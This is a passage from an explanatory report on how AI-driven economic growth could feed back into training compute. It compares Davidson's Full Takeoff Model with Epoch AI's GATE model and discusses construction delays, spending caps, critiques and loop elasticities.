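For a training run of today's size, the short delay is more accurate and may even be too long. Ten per cent of the largest run in 2026 costs between $100 million and $500 million, and a developer could free that much compute within weeks by postponing other work. The long delay applies to runs near the ceiling, where growth in output would matter most.

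Companies can avoid much of the wait if they see the growth coming. If TSMC had started building a fab in 2023 because it expected an AI boom in 2027, the chips would be ready when the boom came. TSMC plans its capacity years ahead, using forecasts from its customers and from the cloud companies they sell to. But building too early risks leaving a fab idle. That risk is harder to justify the more a forecast departs from past growth, so unexpected growth takes longest to turn into compute.

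### Whether AI could shorten the delays

AI could speed up these steps by designing chips and data centres, planning construction and eventually controlling the robots that build them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, argue that robots able to build chip factories could also build more robots. Twice as many robots could then produce twice as much, and any improvement in the robots would accelerate growth. They estimate a roughly 80% chance that this feedback alone could sustain accelerating progress, assuming full automation and no obstacles such as regulation. Their estimate is about 65% for AI that designs better chips but doesn't build them.

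These probabilities concern what would happen after AI and robots had taken over the work. They don't show how much AI will shorten construction before then. The argument relies on general growth theory and past returns to chip research, not on tests of AI tools in fabs.

The clearest example of faster construction is xAI's first Colossus data centre, which people built in 122 days when projects of that size typically took one to two years. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that waiting times can fall, but calls further reductions through robots and AI design very speculative. It expects these reductions to be too small to prevent a slowdown.

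In chip manufacturing, the trend has gone the other way. Wei said in July that developing a new process such as TSMC's A14, building the capacity and raising production now takes five to seven years, because the technology keeps getting more complex. AI could shorten the development work first, since much of it is research and design. But a new fab for an existing process skips most of that work and still takes three to five years to reach full output. If robots halved the construction time and nothing else changed, it would still take about 2.7 to 4.2 years to get from an investment decision to a finished training run.

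## The full loop in Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM), released in 2023, simulates the output loop and the research loop together. He built it to estimate the length of AI *takeoff*, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber's choice of repair, but not the physical part, such as turning the wrench. "Readily" means that firms could profitably adopt AI for a task within a year if they made it a priority. Takeoff describes what AI could do, and firms may be much slower to use it.

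### One time step

Each time step of the simulation goes once around the loop:

1. Multiply algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and the budget of the largest training run to get its effective compute.
2. Find the share of cognitive tasks that AI trained with this much effective compute can perform. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 10^32 FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them, using the algorithms of 2020.
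3. Check that there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. There nearly always is, so the size of the training run usually decides how much AI can automate.
4. Calculate GWP, hardware research and software research from the available workers, equipment and AI.
5. Use the research to raise FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, and multiply GWP by the spending share to get the next budget.

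In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, GWP and the two kinds of research each have their own task-based production function of the kind described earlier. The number of workers and productivity growth not due to AI follow preset paths.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified version of the function for GWP, without weak links:

output = capital^0.5 × labour^(0.5 × (1 − f)) × compute^(0.5 × f)

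Here, f is the share of cognitive tasks that are automated, and compute is the effective compute that runs AI. Suppose effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, which multiplies it by 2.7 each year. AI then adds 50 × f percentage points to GWP growth, which is 5 points when AI does 10% of the tasks and 30 points when it does 60%. The full model includes weak links, so the same growth requires more automation.

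Higher GWP pays for a larger training run, which automates more tasks, and for more chips to run AI on the tasks it can already do. Both raise GWP further.

### Wake-up and the spending caps

The spending share depends on when the "wake-up" mentioned in the previous section happens. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy places it at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, although a footnote still has 3%. He values 20% of tasks at about $10 trillion a year, so 6% would be worth about $3 trillion.

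Several growth rates change at wake-up (all of them continuous). The labour and equipment in hardware research grow 17% a year instead of 4%, and those in software research 25% instead of 20%. World spending on computation grows 22% a year, Davidson's estimate of how fast manufacturers could expand. The fraction of the world's chips in the largest training run grows 75% a year. Together, the last two rates make the largest budget grow 97% a year, or 2.6-fold. (The summary describes the rise in the fraction as threefold a year, but the 72% rate printed beside it is only about a doubling.)

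Davidson caps world spending on computation at 10% of GWP and the largest run at 10% of the world's computation. One run can cost up to 1% of GWP, or about $1.1 trillion in 2026, 3.6 times Cotra's ceiling. People earn 60% of GDP as wages, and he reasons that an economy in which AI does the work of brains might spend a similar share on chips. He reduces this to 10%, partly because AI has other running costs and partly because a shortage of physical inputs could keep payments for AI's work below what people earn now.

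The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the cap as 10%, but an earlier draft apparently used 30%. The report follows the 10% figure with the question "Why 30%?", and a footnote derives a limit of 3% of GWP for a single run. The summary's limit of about 1% fits the 10% figure.

The choice of cap makes little difference, because the simulations typically reach full automation before spending reaches either one. In this model, GWP growth raises the budget directly rather than by raising the cap, because the budget is always a share of GWP, even when that share is far below the maximum. If GWP grows 7% a year instead of 3%, budget growth rises by 4 percentage points, for example from 22% to 26%. Over ten years, this adds 0.17 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to the budget.

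Davidson expects factories to limit the chip supply after wake-up, so he treats these dollars as shorthand for a number of chips. The extra 4 points therefore represent chip makers expanding faster because AI has made the whole economy more productive. The model leaves out the possibility that richer buyers bid up the price of the same chips. This avoids the problem, discussed earlier, that more money may buy few extra chips, but only by assuming that chip production speeds up as much as the rest of the economy.

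It is hard to tell whether AI could already readily automate 6% of tasks in 2026, but investment looks like it does after wake-up in Davidson's model. Spending on AI chips is growing at a continuous rate of 52% a year, and the cost of the largest training run is growing 3.5-fold a year. Both are growing faster than he assumed even for the period after wake-up.

### Results of the 2023 simulations

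Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 20% of tasks, though he considered anything from one to eight plausible. He used several methods to estimate how long it would take to cross this gap.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic, people's investment only | 8 years |
| FTM, people's investment only | 12 years |
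| FTM, including the effects of automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 FTM runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

Dividing four orders of magnitude by an average speed of 0.5 a year gives eight years. The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) gives a longer time, 12 years, because it includes more obstacles, such as the smaller benefit of each researcher when many work at once. Automation then cuts the 12 years to 5.

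A short calculation gives about the same speedup as the simulation. Suppose the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the share of tasks left to people, so that progress is twice as fast when people do half the tasks as when they do all of them. At constant speed, going from 80% human tasks to none takes 0.8 units of time. With the acceleration, it takes 0.8² ÷ 2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times faster.

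Davidson also compared the model's dates with Cotra's for three assumptions about the compute needed.

| FLOP for full automation, 2020 algorithms | Cotra's framework | FTM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 | 12 years |

The summary lists the last difference as 8 years, but the dates it gives are 12 years apart. Cotra's dates are for transformative AI, while Davidson's are for full automation, which he assumed takes ten times as much compute, so the true shift is larger than the table shows.

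Davidson attributes about six years of the speed-up to two effects of partial automation by AI, which together make research faster and raise GWP. Another two years come from faster growth in the share of GWP spent on one training run. Other features of the model push the dates back.

When Davidson varied all the inputs, the median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's framework with the same range of compute requirements. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff. One run in ten reached full automation before 2030, and at least one in ten had not reached it by 2100. With a lower range of compute requirements, centred on 10^31 FLOP, the median date was 2033 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

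These results come from a 2023 model whose inputs have since turned out too low. Davidson expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion, which the largest run of 2026 may already have cost. He also projected that a $1 billion run in 2030 would use the equivalent of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 physical FLOP in 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, that is equivalent to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 60% of his 2030 figure five years early.

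At the recent pace of one OOM every ten months, training runs would reach 10^32 FLOP in late 2027 and 10^36 in 2031, without help from automation. Spending probably cannot grow fast enough to sustain that pace for so long, and Davidson's thresholds are guesses. But if the real dates are anywhere near these, output has much less time to grow before full automation than it had in his simulations.

### Why output matters less than research

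Davidson compares the effects of AI and of people's rising investment on each component of effective compute. In the version of the model without weak links, with effective compute growing 100% a year, AI adds more than people do to software and hardware research once it performs about 25% of cognitive tasks. It adds more than people do to spending on computation once it performs about 45%.

The thresholds differ mainly because equipment, which AI can't replace, accounts for half of the input to producing goods and services, 30% of the input to hardware research and none of the input to software research. Without AI's help, investment in chips also grows a little faster than investment in hardware research (22% a year against 17%), so AI has to contribute more to overtake it.

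This comparison understates the advantage of research, because each percentage point of extra research brings more than a point of progress. Davidson estimates from past data that doubling all the research ever done would produce 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency and 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. An extra point of GWP growth adds only one point to budget growth.

Suppose AI performs 30% of tasks and effective compute grows 100% a year. By Davidson's simplified equations, AI adds 15 percentage points to GWP growth and therefore to budget growth. It adds 30 points to the growth of software research inputs, which would eventually raise the growth of algorithmic efficiency by about 38 points. It also adds 21 points to the growth of hardware research inputs, which would eventually raise the growth of FLOP per dollar by about 109 points.

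"Eventually" can mean many years, because progress depends on cumulative research, which responds slowly when yearly research speeds up. In Davidson's model, the returns also worsen as chips approach physical limits. Even so, the output channel starts well behind.

### Estimating the output channel

The cleanest test would be to rerun the simulation with GWP growth fixed at 3%. Davidson's summary of his sensitivity analysis does not mention such a run. He varied one parameter at a time between a conservative and an aggressive value and listed the seven that affected takeoff most. These include the compute needed for full automation, the size of the gap and the returns to software research, but none concerns GWP or spending. The instructions for the code, Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, describe the same procedure and don't mention an option to switch off the output channel.

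The contribution of AI-driven economic growth can still be estimated from the growth rates in the simulations. Davidson reports median doubling times for GWP, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency at four dates before full automation. The table converts them into OOMs of effective compute a year. "Everything else" means better chips, better algorithms and spending growth of 22% a year, which includes ordinary economic growth of 3%.

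| Years before full automation | GWP doubling time | GWP growth a year | OOMs a year from growth above 3% | OOMs a year from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% | 0.023 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% | 0.417 | 2.60 |

Between ten years and one year before full automation, GWP growth above 3% adds about 0.5 OOMs to the budget, slightly more than tripling it. Drawing straight lines between the four dates gives 0.53, and assuming that growth accelerates smoothly gives 0.46. About half of the gain comes between two years and one year before full automation.

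Over the same nine years, faster growth in FLOP per dollar adds 0.7 to 0.8 OOMs beyond what its initial pace would have produced, and faster growth in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.9 to 1.1. Output growth therefore accounts for a little over a fifth of the extra effective compute. It accounts for a somewhat larger share of the gains due to automation, because some of the faster research comes from people's investment after wake-up rather than from automation.

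The time saved is a smaller fraction, since the other sources of progress would make up much of the difference if output grew at only 3%:

delay for each year of progress = OOMs from extra output growth ÷ OOMs from everything else

Five years before full automation, this ratio is 0.023 ÷ 0.33, or 7%, so a year's progress would take nearly a month longer without the extra growth. The ratio is 19% two years before full automation and 16% one year before. Over the nine years, the delays add up to about nine months, or roughly an eighth of the six years that Davidson attributes to all the effects of automation. If the 16% ratio held through the last year, the total would be about eleven months.

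This is an approximation because the medians for different quantities and dates come from different simulation runs, and no single run may have followed this path. The calculation also assumes that the speed of research depends on the effective compute reached so far, not the calendar date, and it ignores the extra equipment that a larger economy provides for hardware research. On the other hand, Davidson thinks the GWP growth rates are too high, because firms in the model adopt AI without delay.

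Other modelling choices matter more. Davidson estimates that faster software progress, closer to the rate researchers had measured on specific tasks, would bring full automation forward by two to five years. Letting AI make up for a smaller training run by using more computation on each problem would bring it forward by about five years.

Explosive growth also comes late in the simulations, with GWP growth passing 30% only about two years before full automation. As the previous section showed, new data centres and chip factories can take longer than that to build, so much of the extra output would come too late to pay for the final training run.

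| Time from higher output to a finished training run | Extra effective compute by full automation |
|---|---|
| About 1 year (existing factories, finished data centre) | 0.5 OOMs |
| 2.4 years (new data centre) | 0.2 OOMs |
| 3.7 years (new chip factory, fastest case) | 0.1 OOMs |
| 5.7 years (new chip factory, slowest case) | 0.04 OOMs |

The longer delays apply if manufacturers wait for the economy to grow before they build. If they anticipate the growth, the gain could stay close to the one in the top row. But then the supply of chips rises because of their expectations, and they could act on the same expectations even if output never sped up.

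### Objections and Davidson's answers

The main objection to using the FTM for the output loop is that, in the model, AI affects production as soon as it can do a task. Davidson agrees that delays in deployment would postpone the effects of early AI and therefore full automation. But he expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, because these activities face fewer regulations and have no customers who might distrust AI. He also points out that his definition of "readily" already excludes tasks that firms could not hand over to AI within a year. Overall, he judges that deployment delays and other practical difficulties, such as gathering data, lengthen takeoff by about 30%.

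His answer is stronger for the research loop than for the output loop. An AI company can use a new model on its own code the same day, but most of GWP comes from hospitals, shops, building sites and other businesses that have customers and regulators. Chip makers may adopt AI quickly, but they still need years to build factories. Realistic delays would therefore reduce output's contribution more than research's, and on this account the nine-month estimate is more likely too high than too low.

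An anonymous review of Davidson's draft, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, points out that growth can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero, because each round of the loop takes at least as long as that delay. The reviewer asked Davidson either to model the delays or to argue that better AI would eliminate them. Davidson thinks more capable AI could shorten them, in which case the delays would be longest for weak AI and the economic effects would be more sudden once they came.

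The FTM also assumes that displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. Like Jones, Davidson replies that this matters less if AI takes over only parts of jobs. He cites a 2018 finding by Brynjolfsson that most occupations contain some tasks suitable for machine learning, but few consist entirely of them. This is reassuring about the period when AI does 20% of tasks, but much less so about the period when it does 80%, because whole occupations would disappear. Most of the output growth in the simulations occurs in that later period.

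Weak links are a less serious problem for the model because its production functions already include the Baumol effect, as Davidson explained in reply to a reader. It is still unclear how strong that effect should be, since his elasticity of two-thirds is on the high side.

Some omissions work in the opposite direction. In the FTM, AI speeds up research only in hardware and software, so it never leads to a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. Davidson expects the effect of this omission on GWP to be modest at first. Doubling the inputs to production doubles output at once, while doubling research only doubles the rate of improvement, which takes years to have the same effect. He also calls it conservative to assume that chip manufacturing speeds up only as much as the rest of the economy. If companies used AI mainly to expand chip production, compute could grow quickly even with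 little change in GWP. That would strengthen the link from AI to compute, but GWP growth would no longer be a good measure of that link.

The reviewer had broader doubts about the method, comparing it to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer suggested starting the simulation in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following ten years. Another criticism is that the sensitivity analysis varies one parameter while keeping the others at their best-guess values, which can hide the cases where a parameter matters most.

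The output channel may well be such a parameter. If chips and algorithms kept improving only as fast as they do ten years before full automation, while GWP followed the path in the table, losing the extra growth would slow progress by 38% instead of 19% two years before full automation. Output would matter most if research had become difficult but AI was still spreading through the economy.

Davidson acknowledges that the FTM does not model investors deciding whether a training run is worth its cost. Investment follows one set of growth rates before wake-up and another after it, which he calls "hacky assumptions". Investors who expected growth of 30% would have reason to spend a larger share of GWP on AI years in advance, but in the FTM the share rises at the same rate whether the economy is growing by 3% or by 30%. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), makes investment respond to what happens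 in the economy.

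## The full loop when investment is chosen: the GATE model

In GATE, an imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a *social planner*, divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary equipment and AI to make people as well off as possible over time. The model has no ceiling on training budgets and no preset spending share. Spending on AI is limited because output spent on chips can't also feed or house anyone, and because chips become more expensive the faster people try to install them.

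### Consumption now or later

The planner maximises total welfare, which the *GATE* paper defines as

welfare = sum over time of e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person at time t, n is population growth, and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year by default. The parameter η sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to somebody who consumes twice as much.

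People who are about to become rich therefore have little reason to save. In growth models of this kind, an investment is worthwhile only if it earns at least

required return = β + η × growth in consumption per person

The required return is about 8% if consumption per person grows 2% a year, and about 38% if it grows 23% a year. When growth is faster, the planner therefore needs a much higher expected return from AI before giving up consumption to invest in it.

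### From investment to effective compute

AI spending raises effective compute by paying for chips, hardware research and software research. About 30% of installed computing power fails or wears out each year. Software research improves the chips already in use as well as new ones, while hardware research improves only new chips.

Both kinds of research follow the same rule:

growth in efficiency = θ × (efficiency so far)^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ × room left

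The constant θ is set so that the formula matches recent progress, and φ makes further improvements harder to find. "Room left" shrinks from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches its limit, which by default is 100,000 times the 2025 level for hardware and 10,000 times for software. With λ at 0.14, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10%.

AI affects this formula only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. It doesn't take over the researchers' work. GATE is therefore close to a pure model of the output loop. Potlogea and Ho point out that software in GATE can't improve by several orders of magnitude in a year unless the whole economy also grows implausibly fast, for example by more than 1,000% a year.

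### The price of speed

Economists often represent bottlenecks with *adjustment costs*, which rise with the speed of investment. For chips, GATE uses

total cost = stock ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × new power ÷ stock)^χ − 1]

"Stock" is the existing computing power, "new power" is what the planner adds in a year, and H is the computing power a dollar buys when there is no rush to expand. The timescale a is two years, based on a study of 635 chip factory projects. The exponent χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4, compared with 2 for ordinary equipment.

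The table applies these defaults to a stock of 10^28 FLOP a year, GATE's starting value for 2025.

| Yearly spending on chips | New computing power relative to the stock | Average cost relative to an unhurried purchase |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 1.3 times | 16 times |
| $1 trillion | 2.2 times | 46 times |
| $5 trillion | 3.5 times | 144 times |
| $25 trillion | 5.4 times | 459 times |

The first row uses Epoch AI's rough estimate of actual spending in 2024. In the model, that spending roughly doubles the stock in a year after allowing for failed chips, slower than the 2.6-fold growth Epoch AI has measured recently. Spending 125 times as much adds only a little over four times as much computing power. At that higher level, spending a further 10% buys less than 3% more computing power.

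GATE uses adjustment costs in place of construction time. Chips in the model arrive as soon as the planner pays for them, but a real fab that hasn't been built can't produce chips next month at any price. The model may therefore overstate what a sudden rise in spending can achieve, even with such steep prices.

### Training AI and running it

The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. A trained AI can be copied any number of times without more training, but each copy needs compute for every year it runs. For simplicity, GATE treats all training as one continuous run that keeps growing.

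AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. Epoch AI chose this figure partly because it fits the share of world output spent on computing. The share of tasks AI can do stays at 10% until effective training compute reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each order of magnitude (OOM). It reaches 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP, which Epoch AI took from Cotra's work on biological anchors.

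A smaller training run can do the same tasks if AI uses more compute on each one:

compute to replace one worker = minimum × (training needed ÷ training done)^2

If a task needs a training run of 10^30 FLOP and the largest so far is 10^29, replacing a worker takes 100 times the minimum runtime compute. GATE allows at most 100,000 times the minimum, which makes up for a training shortfall of 2.5 orders of magnitude. The largest run therefore has to reach only 10^34 FLOP before AI can do every task, though the hardest tasks will take far more compute to run at first. Further training reduces the runtime compute needed, and the planner chooses it when the saving across all the copies is worth more than the compute used for training.

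The minimum ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task, based on software that reads printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, based on estimates for the human brain. The starting stock of 10^28 FLOP a year could run ten trillion "digital workers" at the easiest task, or ten thousand at the hardest.

### From automation to output

People and digital workers together perform the tasks that make up labour, and labour combines with equipment:

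output = constant × labour^0.65 × equipment^0.35

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, a little below Davidson's two-thirds and about twice the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. By default, displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. If equipment stays fixed and digital workers become unlimited at every task they can do, the earlier formula for the maximum gain becomes

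maximum gain = (human share before ÷ human share after)^1.65

When the share of tasks done by AI rises from 10% to 30%, output can rise by up to 51%. This takes only 1.3 orders of magnitude more training compute, which would take 13 months at the recent pace of one order of magnitude every ten months. This helps explain how growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year while people still do most of the work.

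### Results with the default settings

Potlogea and Ho report that the planner in the default run spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of gross world product (GWP). Epoch AI gave a lower figure of nearly $20 trillion a year, or 20%, in its launch announcement for *GATE* and called it unrealistic. $25 trillion is 125 times the $200 billion that Epoch AI uses for actual spending in 2024, and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. It is also about 25 times the annual rate of AI capital spending in 2026, and more than twice the FTM's cap on all spending on computation.

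The world's total investment is normally about a quarter of its output, so the planner has to take much of the money for AI from ordinary equipment. Potlogea and Ho explain this choice by the potential return. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their tasks would capture much of that value.

The launch announcement describes growth of roughly 6% to 60% a year during the period of automation, or 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%. The largest gains come at high levels of automation and build up over about a decade. Even with modest returns to research, the world can, within two decades, train AI able to do most tasks.

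In the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of the 23% growth that GATE predicts for 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell observed that output would have to rise that fast on average across the whole world, including among people who mine ore by hand. But ordinary growth in 2027 would provide little evidence about GATE's assumptions on automation, because the prediction depends on tens of trillions of dollars of investment that nobody made.

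### Expected growth and extra resources

Economic growth affects AI investment in GATE in two ways. Extra output gives the planner more to spend, and expected growth makes AI worth paying for before that output exists.

In the first year, before AI has added anything to growth, the planner commits 24% of output to AI solely because of the gains it is expected to bring. If the spending share were fixed, the world economy would have to become 125 times as large for the AI budget to increase as much. Extra output has a much smaller effect in the early years. If output grows 23% and the spending share stays the same, the budget also grows 23%, but at these prices it buys only about 6% more new computing power.

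The 125-fold jump exaggerates how strongly real budgets would respond to expected growth, because it also reflects the difference between actual investors and a planner who knows the future. For a fairer comparison, Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks, and lowered the perceived return on research, as for a company that captures only part of the benefit. Initial AI investment fell to about 15% of GWP, or $16 trillion. Doubts about automation account for most of the fall, since starting output was the same in both runs and changing only the return on research had almost no effect.

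Extra resources matter more later, since ten years of 30% annual growth would make any fixed share of output worth nearly 14 times as much. To measure their contribution, Epoch AI would have to rerun GATE without letting AI spending draw on AI-driven growth. Neither the GATE paper nor Potlogea and Ho's article reports such a run.

The optimal level of investment isn't always highest at the start. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) presents DICE-AI, a model of AI, the economy and the climate, in which the optimal share of output to invest in AI first falls and later rises. The share falls over time if AI only speeds up innovation, as ideas become harder to find, and generally rises if AI only automates tasks, because the full benefits of automation take a long time to appear. GATE's planner invests heavily at once because it expects automation to pay off much sooner.

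Real companies also invest ahead of revenue. According to a calculation summarised in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, AI companies' investment plans, if rational, imply that productivity in the AI sector will rise by about 170%. In the moderate scenario, this adds 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, which would raise a ceiling set as a share of GDP by only 0.02 OOMs. Investors can therefore have good reason to spend much more on AI without expecting anything like explosive growth.

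Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why actual spending is so far below GATE's optimum. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, doubt that AI can take over physical work cheaply, or be slow to believe in unprecedented change. Potlogea and Ho admit that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see, but still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

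### Changing the assumptions

According to Epoch AI's documentation, the settings that matter most are the compute needed for full automation, the range of compute over which automation rises, and the returns to hardware and software research. Epoch AI has promised a full sensitivity analysis. Until then, the equations give a reasonable idea of how the main assumptions work.

The next table covers Epoch AI's range for the compute requirement. The two middle columns assume that using more compute on each task replaces as much training as GATE allows.

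| Effective compute for full automation | Training run at which automation starts to rise | Training run that can automate everything | Tasks added per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 10^26.5 | 10^30.5 | 22 points |
| 10^36.5 FLOP (default) | 10^28.1 | 10^34 | 15 points |
| 10^41 FLOP | 10^30.1 | 10^38.5 | 11 points |

A higher requirement delays automation and spreads it over a longer period. The largest training run at the beginning of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute kept growing at its recent pace of one OOM every ten months, full automation would arrive in about 2029, 2031 or 2035, depending on the requirement. These are not GATE's own dates, and spending probably can't sustain that pace, but they show how much the timing depends on the requirement, which Epoch AI calls highly uncertain.

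With higher adjustment costs (χ of 5 instead of 4, or a timescale of four years instead of two), $25 trillion buys about 40% less new computing power in the first year, a loss of only 0.2 OOMs. The planner would probably also spend less and spread the investment over more years.

Lower substitutability weakens the early gains. At an elasticity of 0.3, going from 10% to 30% automation raises output by at most 26% instead of 51%. Potlogea and Ho report that even bottlenecks much stronger than the default usually don't prevent a large acceleration within the first five years. When they combined their two changes to investment with a rule that displaced workers never find other tasks, growth still became explosive around full automation.

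The returns to research are harder to assess because Epoch AI's documents give different values for them. According to the documentation, growth can keep accelerating if the ratio λ ÷ φ stays above 1, and the ratio for software is 1.25. The paper's default values for λ and φ, 0.14 and 0.32, give a ratio of only 0.44. For hardware, the documentation gives 5.2 and the paper's values imply 1.8. The lower figures would make it considerably more expensive to keep improving algorithms and chips.

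GATE's solution method also adds some uncertainty, because it can settle on a poor plan. It searches for the best plan by repeatedly adjusting the planner's choices across about 160 simulated years. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result holds.

### One planner instead of competing companies

Epoch AI also published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who calls GATE an impressive achievement and expects its treatment of hardware and software to become a benchmark. He mainly suggests that follow-up work examine how real investment would differ from the planner's. With complete markets and no spillovers from research, competing investors would make the same choices as the planner. In reality, companies may invest too little because rivals copy their discoveries, or too much because each hopes to win a monopoly. They also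 ignore some of the harm AI could do to others, so Golub doubts that more research would always make society better off.

The planner also puts all the world's training compute into one run. If five equally large developers each trained their own model, the largest run would be 0.7 OOMs smaller, which would lower the automated share by about 11 percentage points at the default settings. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, notes in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* that GATE also sets aside no compute for research experiments. At OpenAI in 2024, only about a tenth of research compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. Applying that ratio would make the largest run another OOM smaller and lower the automated share by a further 15 points, though experiments also produce better algorithms, which GATE counts separately.

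GATE has no markets, so it has no interest rates or wages to compare with real ones. This is a drawback, since market prices could show long before rapid growth happens whether investors expect it.

### Perfect foresight and imperfect tasks

By default, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task and how much compute each step will take. Real investors know neither. The model has an option to add uncertainty, but in Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner becomes certain that full automation is possible once AI automates more than 30% of tasks. A real investor could not conclude that from the same evidence.

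GATE also assumes that enough compute can automate physical work, without any robots. It leaves out shortages of training data, which could delay automation further. But AI in the model never improves technology outside computing, so GATE may understate growth once AI can do a large share of research. Epoch AI left out these improvements partly because they could lead to infinite growth in the model, making the best plan impossible to calculate.

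Golub's biggest concern about the production side is that GATE uses a single, fixed number to describe how well human and AI work combine. An AI that now does routine work for an experienced professional might later supervise or replace that person. Automation may also create new tasks for people, but the list of tasks in GATE never changes. Benzell and Fradkin likewise object that GATE gives every pair of tasks the same elasticity, which makes trimming a hedge and driving a bus as easy to substitute for each other as any other two tasks.

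### AI that exceeds human ability

Greenblatt thinks GATE is far too conservative. He praises how it turns income from automation into investment in chip factories, but calls some of its other assumptions "fatal" because they effectively leave out AI that works faster or better than people. Such AI might speed up research enormously or find ways to build chip factories much more quickly. When he ran GATE's 95th-percentile scenario, progress was much slower than in his own median forecast. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, so he may have missed some settings, but the equations support his main point.

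Because of this omission, GATE has the odd result that training compute falls to zero once AI can do all human tasks, since the main value of training compute in the model is to increase the share of those tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI acknowledges that larger runs might still be valuable for work that no human can do, and warns that GATE is likely to make poor predictions close to and after full automation. The model can't predict how large training budgets would become in an economy that AI had already transformed.

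Potlogea and Ho reply to the reviewers and other critics that GATE attracts objections from both sides. They also worry that adding more bottlenecks would simply force the model to produce ordinary growth. The first point is weak because errors in opposite directions can differ in size and affect different years. Delays in building fabs and adopting AI matter most at the start, whereas superhuman research would matter most near the end. Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying general patterns and says the model's numbers are not forecasts. It lists competing firms, limited data and wider technological progress as priorities for later versions.

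## When the loop sustains itself, and how it compares with faster loops

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) follow the output loop year by year, which takes dozens of inputs. A shorter test shows whether a loop can keep accelerating without outside help. It multiplies the *elasticities* of all the links in the loop, where a link's elasticity is the percentage by which its result rises when its input rises by 1%. (This differs from the elasticity of substitution used earlier, which measures how easily one input can replace another.) If the product is above 1, a 1% increase leads to a further increase of more than 1% after one trip around the loop, and each round is larger than the one before. If it is below 1, the rounds shrink and the effect dies out.

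### Machines that need workers and machines that replace them

Take an economy that always invests a quarter of its output in new machines, and in which

output = machines^0.4 × workers^0.6

With 10% more machines, output rises by only 3.9%, and so does investment. But the larger stock of machines needs 10% more investment to keep growing at the same rate, so growth slows. The strength of this loop is 0.4, and investing a larger share of output doesn't change it. An economy that invests 30% of its output instead of 25% becomes richer, but its growth eventually falls back to the old rate.

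The loop is weak because higher output pays for more machines but doesn't add more people. As each worker gets more equipment, each additional machine adds less output. If machines can do a share f of the workers' tasks, the exponent on machines rises to 0.4 + 0.6f, which is 0.7 when they do half the tasks and 1 when they do all of them. When the exponent is 1, 10% more machines produce 10% more output, which pays for 10% more investment, so the growth rate stays constant. Anything else that raises output, such as better technology, then makes growth accelerate.

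Trammell and Korinek consider this first step the more dependable one. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough on its own.

### What the saving rate does once AI can do all the work

When the loop has a strength of 1, the saving rate determines how fast the economy grows. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how much saving it would take to reach growth of 30% a year. In their model, AI can do everything a worker does, investment pays for both AI workers and ordinary equipment, and technology never improves. Their result is equivalent to

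growth = 30% × saving rate × ($150,000 ÷ cost of an AI worker)^0.7 − depreciation

They base the cost estimate on the human brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, matching it for a year takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the hardware to do that cost around $15,000 in 2023. The table leaves out depreciation.

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth at 20% saving | Growth at 25% saving | Growth at 40% saving |
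|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 7.5% | 12% |
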